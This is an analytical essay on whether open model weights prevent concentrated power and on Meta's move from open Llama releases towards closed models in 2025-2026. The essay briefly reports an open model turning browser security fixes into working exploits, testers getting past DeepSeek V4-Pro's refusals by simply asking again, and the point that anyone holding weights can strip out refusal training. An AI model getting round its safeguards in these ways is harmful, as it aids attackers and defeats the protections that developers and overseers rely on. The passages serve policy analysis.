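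A more serious problem for the argument about power is that these measurements compare open models with the closed models available to the public, while a laboratory's own staff often have something better. Davidson and colleagues cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 but didn't release until June. An open model that trails the best public model by four months could easily trail the best private one by seven.

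How much a delay matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla worked from data by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. If that length doubles every *d* months and open models trail by *g* months, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

R = 2^(*g*/*d*)

Mozilla puts the gap at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which makes R about 1.74. At that ratio, an open model might manage a seven-hour task when a closed one manages a twelve-hour task, which is close enough for most office work. But if the doubling time fell to two months and the gap stayed the same, R would rise to about 4.6.

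Davidson and colleagues cite a much more extreme possibility, Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The forecast depends on full automation, which may arrive gradually or reach several companies at once. Mozilla's figures contain a hint that open models are instead catching up, since the length of tasks they can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. Premise 3 is therefore true for ordinary uses today, but it could fail in the situation that most worries people who fear concentrated power.

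### Premise 4: enough people can run them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta alone owned about 10%, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch bases its ownership estimates on company disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage. Because AI chips differ in speed, it expresses computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

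Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it rather than the company that uses it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch also estimated that the five best-equipped AI laboratories, including Meta's, had the use of less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That leaves a great deal of computing power on which other people could run open models.

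Computing power may become more concentrated. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. Power would then be concentrated even if every model were open, because almost nobody else would have the chips to run one at scale.

For now, someone with a model's weights can at least move between cloud companies. A business running Kimi on Amazon's machines can move it to Google's, whereas a customer whom OpenAI refuses can't take GPT-6 elsewhere. Depending on several sellers instead of one is a real gain, even if most of them are giants. People can avoid the clouds altogether by running smaller models on their own computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year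 earlier or less. Users who want complete independence therefore have to accept models that are more months behind the frontier than those they could rent.

Large institutions can also run more copies of the same model, as Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds Meta's models, was using the equivalent of 996,000 H100s in December 2025 (range 606,000 to 1,638,000). A small company with eight H100s and the same model would have roughly one 125,000th of that capacity. The gap hardly matters for answering customers' emails, but it matters a lot for finding software flaws or testing research ideas, where the side that can try more things usually wins.

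China provides evidence that having the most chips doesn't mean controlling everything. Chinese companies make the best open models, though they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5. Catching up with a leading model takes much less computing than building it first. Widder and colleagues were right that building models takes large resources, which the public still lacks, but more companies have enough of them than their argument might suggest.

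### Premise 5: developers will keep releasing models

Nobody can take back released weights, but they lose value as AI improves. If the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, it grows about 4.5-fold in the year after an open model's release. Users who want to keep up need someone to publish a successor, and no licence obliges a developer to do so. A business that has trained its staff and adapted its software around one family of models is in a weak position if the developer stops releasing new versions.

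This has already happened to users of more than one company's models. Alibaba, known for its open Qwen models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API in spring 2026. About a week later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of what users lost when Meta didn't publish Muse Spark's weights. Muse Spark scored 155.1, and GPT-5.4 Pro, a leading closed model at the time, scored 157.7. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released openly twelve days after Muse Spark, scored 151.6. By publishing the weights, Meta could therefore have closed more than half the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.4 Pro. The uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap, so they only suggest that one company's decision can noticeably affect how good the best open model is.

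The best protection against such decisions is a choice of suppliers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China kept releasing strong models, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) considered GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 good enough for many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. They didn't think this was true of DeepSeek's celebrated R1 in 2025. So a user disappointed by Meta can switch to another supplier. But the strongest alternatives are mostly Chinese, and governments can intervene. Mozilla noted that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Premise 5 is true of the field so far, though not of every company in it.

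### Premise 6: release does less harm than it prevents

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has usually been good for software and for AI. But they argue that the risks of opening some future models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers shouldn't open those models, at least initially. Their argument depends heavily on release being irreversible, since a company can open a closed model later but can't take back one it has published. They also look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers access to a model or letting more people take part in decisions about it.

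Kapoor and Bommasani focus on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. They assess it in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also summarizes. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, examines existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not clearly assessed the added risk. They thought the added risk was low in some cases, including the automated search for software flaws.

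The US government took a similar approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. The agency saw a benefit in making AI tools available to small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals. But Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes officials as writing that measuring the added risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even if they could predict a model's abilities perfectly. They found too little evidence to justify restrictions, which is weaker than finding that open models are safe, and said they had little insight into future models.

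The 2024 judgment that AI adds little risk in hacking now looks out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

Kapoor and Bommasani's six steps still help interpret such a result. The threat is a criminal who attacks people before their software updates. The existing risk includes skilled humans and closed models, and the main defense is to shorten the wait for the update. The experiment is good evidence that an open model can carry out the attack cheaply. It is weaker evidence about what the open release added, because that depends on how often a closed model's developer, who can monitor and ban users, would have stopped the same criminal. AISI found that open models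 put up little resistance. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a well-staffed technology company can start using a new model faster than many hospitals can. The gap between closed and open models helps slower defenders. AISI describes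 it as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

Whether premise 6 holds therefore depends on what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues reach much the same view, though they start from the opposite danger, that too few people have access. They would make AI help with strategy widely available, and would give hacking abilities to the people who protect critical systems before releasing those abilities more widely. They would restrict military research abilities but have several government bodies oversee them. They want employees and auditors to have access to AI that can do AI research, so that no executive can use it in secret. Above all, they want to prevent any single person or group from having sole access.

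Developers can do most of this without publishing weights, by giving outsiders access through an API. That lets them keep the controls that Davidson and colleagues also recommend, such as training models to refuse to help with a coup. Anyone who holds the weights can remove that training, so publishing them may help a general who wants an obedient model.

### What the argument supports if it is sound

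The argument supports different conclusions depending on which kind of concentrated power it is meant to prevent. One kind is the ordinary power of a supplier, which can raise prices, impose rules or cut off a customer. A good open model limits this power even if it is some months old, because customers can switch to it. The supplier can then charge extra only for whatever its newer model does better. This version of the argument is sound on the evidence from 2026. It requires several developers to keep releasing good open models, though none of them has to release its best model on the day of launch.

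The other kind of power belongs to a company or government that gets far ahead of everyone else. A model that trails by several months offers little protection against that, particularly if progress speeds up. Here the argument does require access to the strongest model, even if its developer uses it only internally. But that model is also the most likely to be dangerous in the hands of criminals, and nobody can restrict it again once its weights are public. Giving several independent parties controlled access would address the concentration of power with less of that risk, provided that neither the developer nor the government could quietly withdraw that access. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore weakest as a case for publishing weights when one company or government is far ahead, even though concentrated power is most dangerous then.

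In the more modest version, a release's value depends on how long it is delayed. An old model adds little if a better one is already free. On Raschka's figures, the best open model is about three months behind the frontier, so a company whose model matched the frontier at launch would have to publish it within about three months to give users something better than they already had. If the model was two months behind at launch, the company would have about one month. The deadline is later for people who can't or won't use Chinese models, since the best American alternative is almost six months behind.

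## January to July 2025: Llama 4, the new laboratory and the hiring

### DeepSeek and the plan to lead

Meta's position among open developers weakened in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Meta had released Llama 3.3 about a month earlier. ETCentric's *Meta Unveils Multimodal Llama 4 Models, Previews Behemoth* cites the technology site VentureBeat's view that the newest Llama was "already looking outdated" and that DeepSeek had "forced some kind of reckoning" at Meta.

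DeepSeek damaged Llama's standing more than it damaged Meta's apps. Meta could copy whatever DeepSeek published, and Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that it hoped to (call transcript reproduced in Steiner, 2025, *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’*). But his business case for openness depended on outside developers building their tools around Llama. If they built around a Chinese model instead, Meta would get fewer improvements that fitted its own systems.

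Zuckerberg replied that there would be one open-source standard worldwide and that "it's important that it's an American standard". He said DeepSeek had only strengthened Meta's conviction. The argument for an American standard is about which country supplies the model everyone uses. A government could accept it without sharing the concern about power gathering in a few companies.

Two of his other remarks on the call are in tension. When an analyst asked about openness, he compared Llama to Meta's published data centre designs. Meta "weren't first to building the system", he said, so keeping its designs secret would have given it little advantage. Yet he had opened the call by saying that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". By his reasoning about the data centres, Meta would give up more of an advantage by sharing its models once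 it led.

Zuckerberg also expected that in 2025 someone would be able to build an AI that could program like a mid-level engineer. He thought the first company to do so would have a meaningful advantage in AI research, and he doubted that Meta would offer its own version to outsiders soon. He was describing an ability that Meta would use internally first, even before Llama 4's disappointing release.

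### Llama 4, the leaderboard and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), the smaller, Scout, has 109 billion weights and the larger, Maverick, has 400 billion. Both use only 17 billion weights at a time because they process each piece of text with a few specialised parts, called experts, and skip the others. This saves computation but not memory, since any expert may be needed next. Even quantized to half a byte per weight, Scout takes up about 55 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card held in 2025. At the same precision, the smallest Llama 3.1 model needs about 4 gigabytes. Hobbyists who had run earlier Llamas at home therefore got less out of this release than cloud companies did.

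The dispute that followed concerned Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, where visitors type a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Maverick ranked highly, but testers noticed that the version on the leaderboard, which Meta had tuned for conversation, was not the one it had released. As Willison (2025) recorded, LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules and added the downloadable version. According to AINews, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

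Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one. Still, a developer choosing a model by its rank would have downloaded a worse model than the one voters had liked. Outsiders could discover this because they had the weights and could compare the two versions. A closed developer that tuned a model for the leaderboard in the same way would be harder to catch.

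Private testing made the rankings even less reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests and found that a few developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. Picking the highest of many uncertain scores inflates the result even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 models were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

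That calculation is only an illustration, because Meta's variants surely differed in quality and nobody outside the company knows which scores it discarded. Singh and colleagues say that Google, OpenAI and Amazon also benefited from private testing. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

The harshest account came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told the Financial Times as he was leaving that "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said Zuckerberg had been very upset, had lost confidence in everyone involved and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun's senior position makes him a better source on Zuckerberg's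 reaction than on how the team ran its tests. By his own account he had hardly worked on Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he thinks the whole approach is a dead end.

Meta had also previewed a third model, Behemoth, with 2 trillion weights, which it used to train the other two. Meta called it one of the smartest language models in the world but had not released it by June. Lockwood concludes in *Llama 4*, a set of technical notes, that Meta abandoned it because it performed poorly. If so, Behemoth is no evidence that Meta had changed its mind about openness, since a company may well withhold a disappointing model whatever its views on power. Few people could have run it anyway, because even at half a byte per weight it would need at least thirteen top-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

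Meta was falling behind its competitors and losing staff. *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) listed researchers and engineers who had left over the previous year, including Boris Cherny, who went to Anthropic and created its programming tool Claude Code. Meta had also reorganised its generative AI teams several times in two years, and it had no reasoning model like the one that had made DeepSeek famous.

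### Half of Scale AI, without votes

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hire its chief executive, the 28-year-old Alexandr Wang. Scale's contractors label images, clean up text and help test models for AI developers. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, reported that Meta would hold 49% of the company, which Scale said was now worth more than $29 billion. That is nearly fifteen times the $2 billion in sales that Scale expected for 2025, a figure given by Fortune (2025).

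Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Scale remained a separate company under an interim chief executive, Jason Droege. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board and brought a small group of colleagues to Meta. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already used similar deals to hire the leaders of start-ups without buying the companies. Goldman pointed out that regulators find it harder to block an arrangement that isn't an acquisition.

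The deal is awkward for Zuckerberg's argument about power. In 2024 he had complained that Meta depended on Apple, a competitor that controlled something Meta needed. The deal put Scale's customers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in a similar position, since they now depended on a supplier almost half owned by Meta. Meta's stake carries no votes, which limits what it can make Scale do, but Scale is still not neutral, because Meta's head of AI sits on Scale's board and Meta gains when Scale does well.

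### The memo of 30 June

Zuckerberg set out the new organisation in a memo to staff on 30 June, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full. He put all of Meta's AI work into one unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It included the teams that built Llama, the product teams, FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded in 2013, and a small new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. The stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone".

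Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of the unit. He reported to Zuckerberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the software site GitHub who had already advised Meta for a year, led the unit with him and ran AI products and applied research. LeCun, who had won computer science's top prize, answered to Wang, whom he later called inexperienced in research. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) had warned that Meta's scientists might not welcome a chief who was not a computer scientist.

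The memo listed eleven other recruits. According to Zuckerberg's descriptions, seven had helped build OpenAI's models. They included Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models. Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google DeepMind and Joel Pobar from Anthropic. Johan Schalkwyk had worked at Google and then on the voice assistant Maya. Almost all came from laboratories that kept their best models closed.

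Zuckerberg promised to continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which he valued for powering Meta's assistant and internal agents, while the new laboratory tried to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He did not mention open source in the memo. The omission proves little, because the memo was about jobs and reporting lines, but in January he had presented the success of Llama and of open source as the same goal.

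Zuckerberg said Meta's "company structure" allowed it to act with more conviction and boldness. He controls most of the shareholder votes, so investors who disliked the plan could sell their shares but could not outvote him.

### What Meta paid for people

Reports of the hiring mix up very different sums. The size of Meta's investment in Scale is confirmed, and Meta recorded $13.79 billion of it as a shareholding. The investment bought a stake in a working business, so not all of it was the price of hiring Wang. Bloomberg estimated his own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion, though much of that presumably reflects what he already owned as a co-founder of Scale.

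The best-known figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He was in a position to hear about such offers, but he also had reasons to make Meta look desperate and the employees who stayed look loyal. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the recruitment to a home break-in. Goldman called the $100 million offers "rumored", and her earlier article cited reports of seven- to nine-figure packages for dozens of researchers, a range from $1 million to just under $1 billion.

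The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million in cash and shares over four years, and that Meta had then offered him about $250 million over the same period. He might receive as much as $100 million of that in the first year.

| Sum | Basis | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $14.3 billion | Announced by the companies | 49% of Scale AI, with Wang's move to Meta as part of the deal |
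| More than $5 billion | Bloomberg's estimate | Wang's own cash and equity in the deal |
| Up to $100 million each | Altman's claim | Signing bonuses offered to OpenAI staff |
| Seven to nine figures each | Press reports | Packages offered to dozens of researchers |
| About $250 million | The New York Times | One researcher's offer, spread over four years |

A signing bonus is more generous than a four-year package of the same size because the employee usually gets the money soon after joining. Meta pays much of its other compensation in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares on set dates if the employee is still there. A researcher who leaves after a year loses the shares due later, and the units' value rises and falls with Meta's share price.

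Meta's accounts do not report the new laboratory's pay separately. At the end of June 2025, the company as a whole had $46.75 billion of share awards not yet recorded as an expense, to be recognised over an average of about three years. Share-based pay in research and development was $4.08 billion for the quarter, only about 8% more than a year earlier, but most of the famous recruits had barely started. In October, The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) quoted Meta's warning that pay, "particularly AI talent", would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026. The offers were evidently large enough to affect Meta's overall costs, though this evidence can't confirm any individual offer.

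Not everyone accepted Meta's offers or stayed. Goldman cited an investor who knew of three candidates choosing OpenAI or Anthropic instead. Wired reported in August 2025 that two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. LeCun later left to start his own company. He said only that the future would tell whether the offers, which went as high as $100 million, had been a good idea.

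### Data centres cost far more than people

Even the largest of these packages is small compared with Meta's capital spending. Eleven recruits at $100 million each would cost $1.1 billion, about 1.5% of the capital spending Meta expected for 2025. Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) reported Meta's last forecast for 2025, and Meta (2026) gave its first forecast for 2026 in January 2026.

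| When Meta gave the forecast | Year covered | Capital spending, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2025 | 60–65 |
| October 2025 | 2025 | 70–72 |
| January 2026 | 2026 | 115–135 |
| July 2026 | 2026 | 130–145 |
| October 2026 | 2026 | 135–145 |

In January 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that most of that year's capital spending would go to the core business, which includes choosing which posts and adverts people see. She added that the split was hard to measure because Meta can move servers between jobs. A year later the company attributed the increase in capital spending to both the new laboratory and the core business.

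The computing power also helped with hiring. In July 2025 Zuckerberg emphasised "unparalleled compute" when explaining why researchers were joining Meta (Meta, 2025). He described Prometheus, a cluster of AI chips that would draw more than a gigawatt of power when it opened in 2026, and Hyperion, which could grow to five gigawatts over several years. In 2024 he had said that openness helped Meta attract researchers. If chips and pay could now attract them, Meta had less need to release free models for that purpose.

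Meta at first paid for its AI mostly with advertising revenue, but has since borrowed heavily. Its long-term debt grew from $28.8 billion in June 2025 to $83.7 billion a year later. At that point it also reported cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. In October 2026 Gerut reported that the company would shift money from its loss-making virtual reality business and create a new class of stock to help fund AI.

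### How the spending changes the case for free weights

Spending on this scale put more pressure on Meta to earn money from AI itself. In January 2025 Li had already mentioned paid recommendations and a premium version of Meta's assistant as later possibilities.

Advertising could still cover much of the cost. The midpoint of Meta's latest forecast for 2026 capital spending is about $69 billion higher than the midpoint of its last forecast for 2025. If all of that increase went on servers, whose cost Meta spreads over five and a half years, one year's extra purchases would add about $12.5 billion a year to its expenses. A 5% increase in advertising revenue, which was running at about $252 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, would cover that.

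But if Meta keeps buying at the higher rate, the extra expense will grow with each year's purchases. By the sixth year it would reach the full $69 billion, more than a quarter of that advertising revenue, before electricity, staff or interest. Better adverts might pay for a short burst of spending, but to spend at this rate for years, Meta would need either very strong growth in advertising or a new source of income. Selling access to models is an obvious candidate.

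Higher running costs made any saving from outsiders' work more valuable. But DeepSeek weakened this reason for releasing Llama, because Meta could now learn from other people's open models while keeping its own closed. The saving also applied only to the computing Meta used to run such models, which was not the larger part of its computing in 2025.

This spending is not evidence of Meta's motive, because a company that wanted to give everyone the best model in the world would need the same researchers and chips as one that wanted to sell it. Zuckerberg's January goal, an open Llama that led the field, was expensive too. But the spending did make it harder for him to give the model away on principle, because he now had far more money to recover and more people to persuade that doing so was sensible.

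### Early talk of a closed model

The New York Times reported in mid-July 2025 that Wang and a few other senior members of the new laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Its sources called the talks preliminary, and Zuckerberg would have to approve any change. Meta said its position on open source had not changed. It said it planned to keep releasing leading open models, but that it had never released everything and expected to train a mix of open and closed models.

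Meta was discussing closing its models at a time when it was behind and had little to lose by releasing them. Its competitive position explains this better than a fear of dangerous abilities or a wish to protect existing sales, because its models were unremarkable and it sold almost no access to them. DeepSeek had taken much of the attention that a free Llama used to attract, and the new team expected to reach the frontier within about a year, when it would have a lead worth protecting. The prospect of future sales could also have been a reason.

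Habit may also have played a part, since most of the named recruits had spent years at companies that normally kept their best models closed. A conversation among new managers is weaker evidence about Meta than a decision by Zuckerberg, who published his own views about two weeks later.

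## July 2025 to April 2026: from a letter urging caution to a closed model

### The letter of 30 July 2025

Meta published Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter of about 600 words, on 30 July 2025, the day it reported its quarterly results. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He thought the open question was what people would use it for.

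Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry, whom he didn't name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence, an assistant that knows its user well and helps with whatever that person values. He argued that 90% of people were farmers two hundred years ago, that technology had since freed most of them for other pursuits, and that progress had come from individuals following their own aspirations. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and he expected glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears to become people's main computers.

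The contrast is less sharp than he made it sound. An assistant that could help anyone achieve their goals could also do many jobs, and Zuckerberg gave no reason to think employers wouldn't use it that way. Meta was planning some of this automation itself. Zuckerberg told investors the same day that every business would soon have its own AI, just as it has an email address, and that Meta was testing such agents in several countries. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently named customer support among the first jobs AI might replace. Meta and its rivals differed mainly in whom they expected to serve first, and consumers were the obvious choice for a company with more than 3.4 billion daily users.

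Zuckerberg also used "power" to mean that people would decide what their assistant worked on. Open weights let people possess and alter a model, but Meta would deliver this assistant through its own products and would still decide what it refused to do and when it changed. An assistant that watches through its user's glasses would also give Meta a great deal of personal data, whereas in 2024 Zuckerberg had recommended open weights partly because they let people keep their data to themselves.

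The sentence that drew the most attention came near the end of the letter. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Just before this he said that the benefits should be shared as broadly as possible, and just after it that a free society requires empowering people as much as possible. He didn't commit Meta to opening or closing anything or say what the concerns were. Nolan included the danger that AI might replace "large swaths of society", but Zuckerberg used those words to describe a purpose others might give superintelligence, which Meta could not prevent by keeping its own weights secret.

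### What remained of the 2024 case

The July 2024 letter was a case for open weights, written largely for developers. A year later Zuckerberg mentioned neither developers nor Llama.

| Claim in the July 2024 letter | What Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI's benefits should reach as many people as possible | Much the same |
| Power should not gather in a few companies | A related objection to directing superintelligence centrally |
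| Open source is necessary for a good future | Meta must be careful about what it opens |
| Openness makes AI safer | Safety may be a reason to withhold superintelligence |
| Developers need weights to alter models, protect their data and avoid dependence | Nothing |
| Meta needs an open standard so that no rival can control it as Apple does | Nothing on standards, but glasses would give Meta a device of its own |
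| Meta loses little by giving models away | Nothing |
| Closing American models would not keep them from China | Nothing |

Zuckerberg still aimed to spread AI widely but dropped every argument for doing so by publishing weights. Some of the omissions may mean little, since a short statement of purpose can't repeat everything in a long essay. But brevity doesn't explain the change on safety, where he replaced an argument with nearly its opposite.

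In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that large institutions could hold off small attackers by running more copies of similar models. That might be true of ordinary models but not of superintelligence, because one attacker with a sufficiently capable model might do damage that no number of defending copies could prevent. He had admitted to Patel that he was unsure about biological weapons. He did not make this point in the letter, so readers could not tell which step of his earlier argument he had given up.

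Zuckerberg also did not say what should be done about the danger he had previously thought worse, that an untrustworthy company or government might have a far stronger AI than everyone else. Withholding the strongest models leaves them with the companies that built them, and he wrote only that Meta would be careful.

Zuckerberg had already mentioned the safety condition to Fridman in 2023 and to Patel in 2024, but as a qualification to a strong argument for openness. In July 2025 he stated the condition without making that argument.

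### What he told investors the same day

During Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and pushed for greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg replied that he didn't think it had "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading open models.

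He then gave investors reasons for keeping models closed. Some models were becoming so big that few others could use them, he said, and Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether releasing one was helpful or was "primarily helping competitors", a concern he had left out of the letter. His last reason was the safety concerns that arise near "real superintelligence".

Size alone is a weak reason to keep a model closed. The largest Llama 3.1 model was already too big for most people's computers, since even at half a byte per weight it needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Zuckerberg released it anyway, arguing that cloud companies could host it and developers could use it to train smaller models. Behemoth would have needed several times as many chips, which would have cost more but wouldn't have stopped a cloud company from hosting it. Size does affect who benefits most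 from a release, because large companies, some of which compete with Meta, make up more of a bigger model's direct users.

Zuckerberg's worry about competitors is harder to dismiss, but it contradicts what he had written a year earlier. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared the two statements. In 2024 he had said that people who worried about Meta giving up a technical advantage were missing the big picture. DeepSeek had since overtaken Meta, and The New York Times reported that DeepSeek had built its chatbot partly with Meta's open-source code.

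Under the simple rule for when release pays, Zuckerberg was worried more about the lead Meta would hand to rivals, *L*, than about forgone income, *F*. He didn't mention lost sales, and little on the call suggests they were an immediate concern. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expected no significant revenue from generative AI in 2025 or 2026. Zuckerberg said Meta usually spends a few years getting a product to very large scale before trying to earn much from it. He also expected a higher return from using Meta's chips for its own products than from renting them to other companies.

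But the plan for a personal assistant made *F* likely to grow, because an assistant that knows its user and acts for them is much closer to being the product than a chatbot that helps sell adverts on Instagram. Zuckerberg had told Patel that this change would make release harder to justify.

On the call, Zuckerberg also gave some idea of what lay behind the claim that superintelligence was in sight. Meta's teams had adapted Llama 4 into agents that could help improve Facebook's algorithm. He called this profound but said it was happening "in low volume", and he doubted that it had contributed much to the quarter's results. Meta had published Llama 4's weights in April, so even if these first signs of self-improvement were a reason for caution, anyone could already have tried the same thing.

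He also said he had become more convinced that small, talented teams were best for frontier research, ideally "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". In 2024 he had expected many outside developers to keep Llama competitive. Both views could be right, since a small team can train a model that thousands of outsiders then make cheaper to run. But he now attributed frontier progress to a few people whom Meta could hire, and outsiders had a smaller part in his plans.

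### Was Meta's position unchanged?

Zuckerberg's answer to Anmuth closely resembled the statement Meta gave The New York Times in mid-July, which began "Our position on open source AI is unchanged". Both were literally accurate, because he had said in 2024 that he wasn't committed to releasing everything, and Meta had never released everything.

But "a mix of open and closed models" could mean that Meta would open its best language model and keep lesser projects closed, or the reverse. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta had published the weights of each main Llama model it launched. Developers most needed to know whether it would continue to do so, and the statement gave them almost no indication, because the same words could describe Meta's position either way.

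Most observers thought something had changed. Nolan wrote that Meta might be preparing to open fewer of its models as they approached superintelligence, and Engadget thought Zuckerberg was laying the groundwork for a shift while playing it down. SiliconANGLE reported that he would keep superintelligence proprietary, which went further than what he had written. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called Meta's move away from open-source Llama a "critical pivot". It argued that the day's announcements eased a transition that might have looked like an embarrassing admission that Meta's first approach was misguided.

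The technology writer M.G. Siegler responded to the sentence about being careful with "Bye bye open source" (*A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*). He found the safety reason suspicious because Meta had pressed on with Llama when much of the industry was objecting on safety grounds. His objection has some force but isn't conclusive, since someone can consistently think that the models of 2023 were safe to release and that a superintelligence would not be. Zuckerberg could have addressed the suspicion by saying which capabilities would lead Meta to withhold a model, but he had declined to do that in 2024 and did not do it now.

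Siegler had given a commercial explanation two weeks earlier. He argued that outside developers had not put Llama ahead of its rivals, while other laboratories could distill it into something better. Meta had apparently asked partners to share the cost of developing Llama, but none agreed (Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*). He expected Meta to keep its newest models closed and open some older and smaller ones, and he thought this might be the right decision. His forecast was close to what Meta did in 2026, which supports the commercial explanation, although a cautious company might have done the same.

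Some commentators saw more continuity. PYMNTS's *Meta Pours Billions Into AI While Reality Labs Bleeds Cash* said superintelligence had "not really" cooled Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for open source, citing his promise that Meta would remain a leader. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, described the superintelligence project as an extension of Meta's long effort to build products that hold people's attention and sell adverts. Mike Proulx, an analyst at Forrester, disagreed and told her that Meta was focused on building the best and most powerful models, "period".

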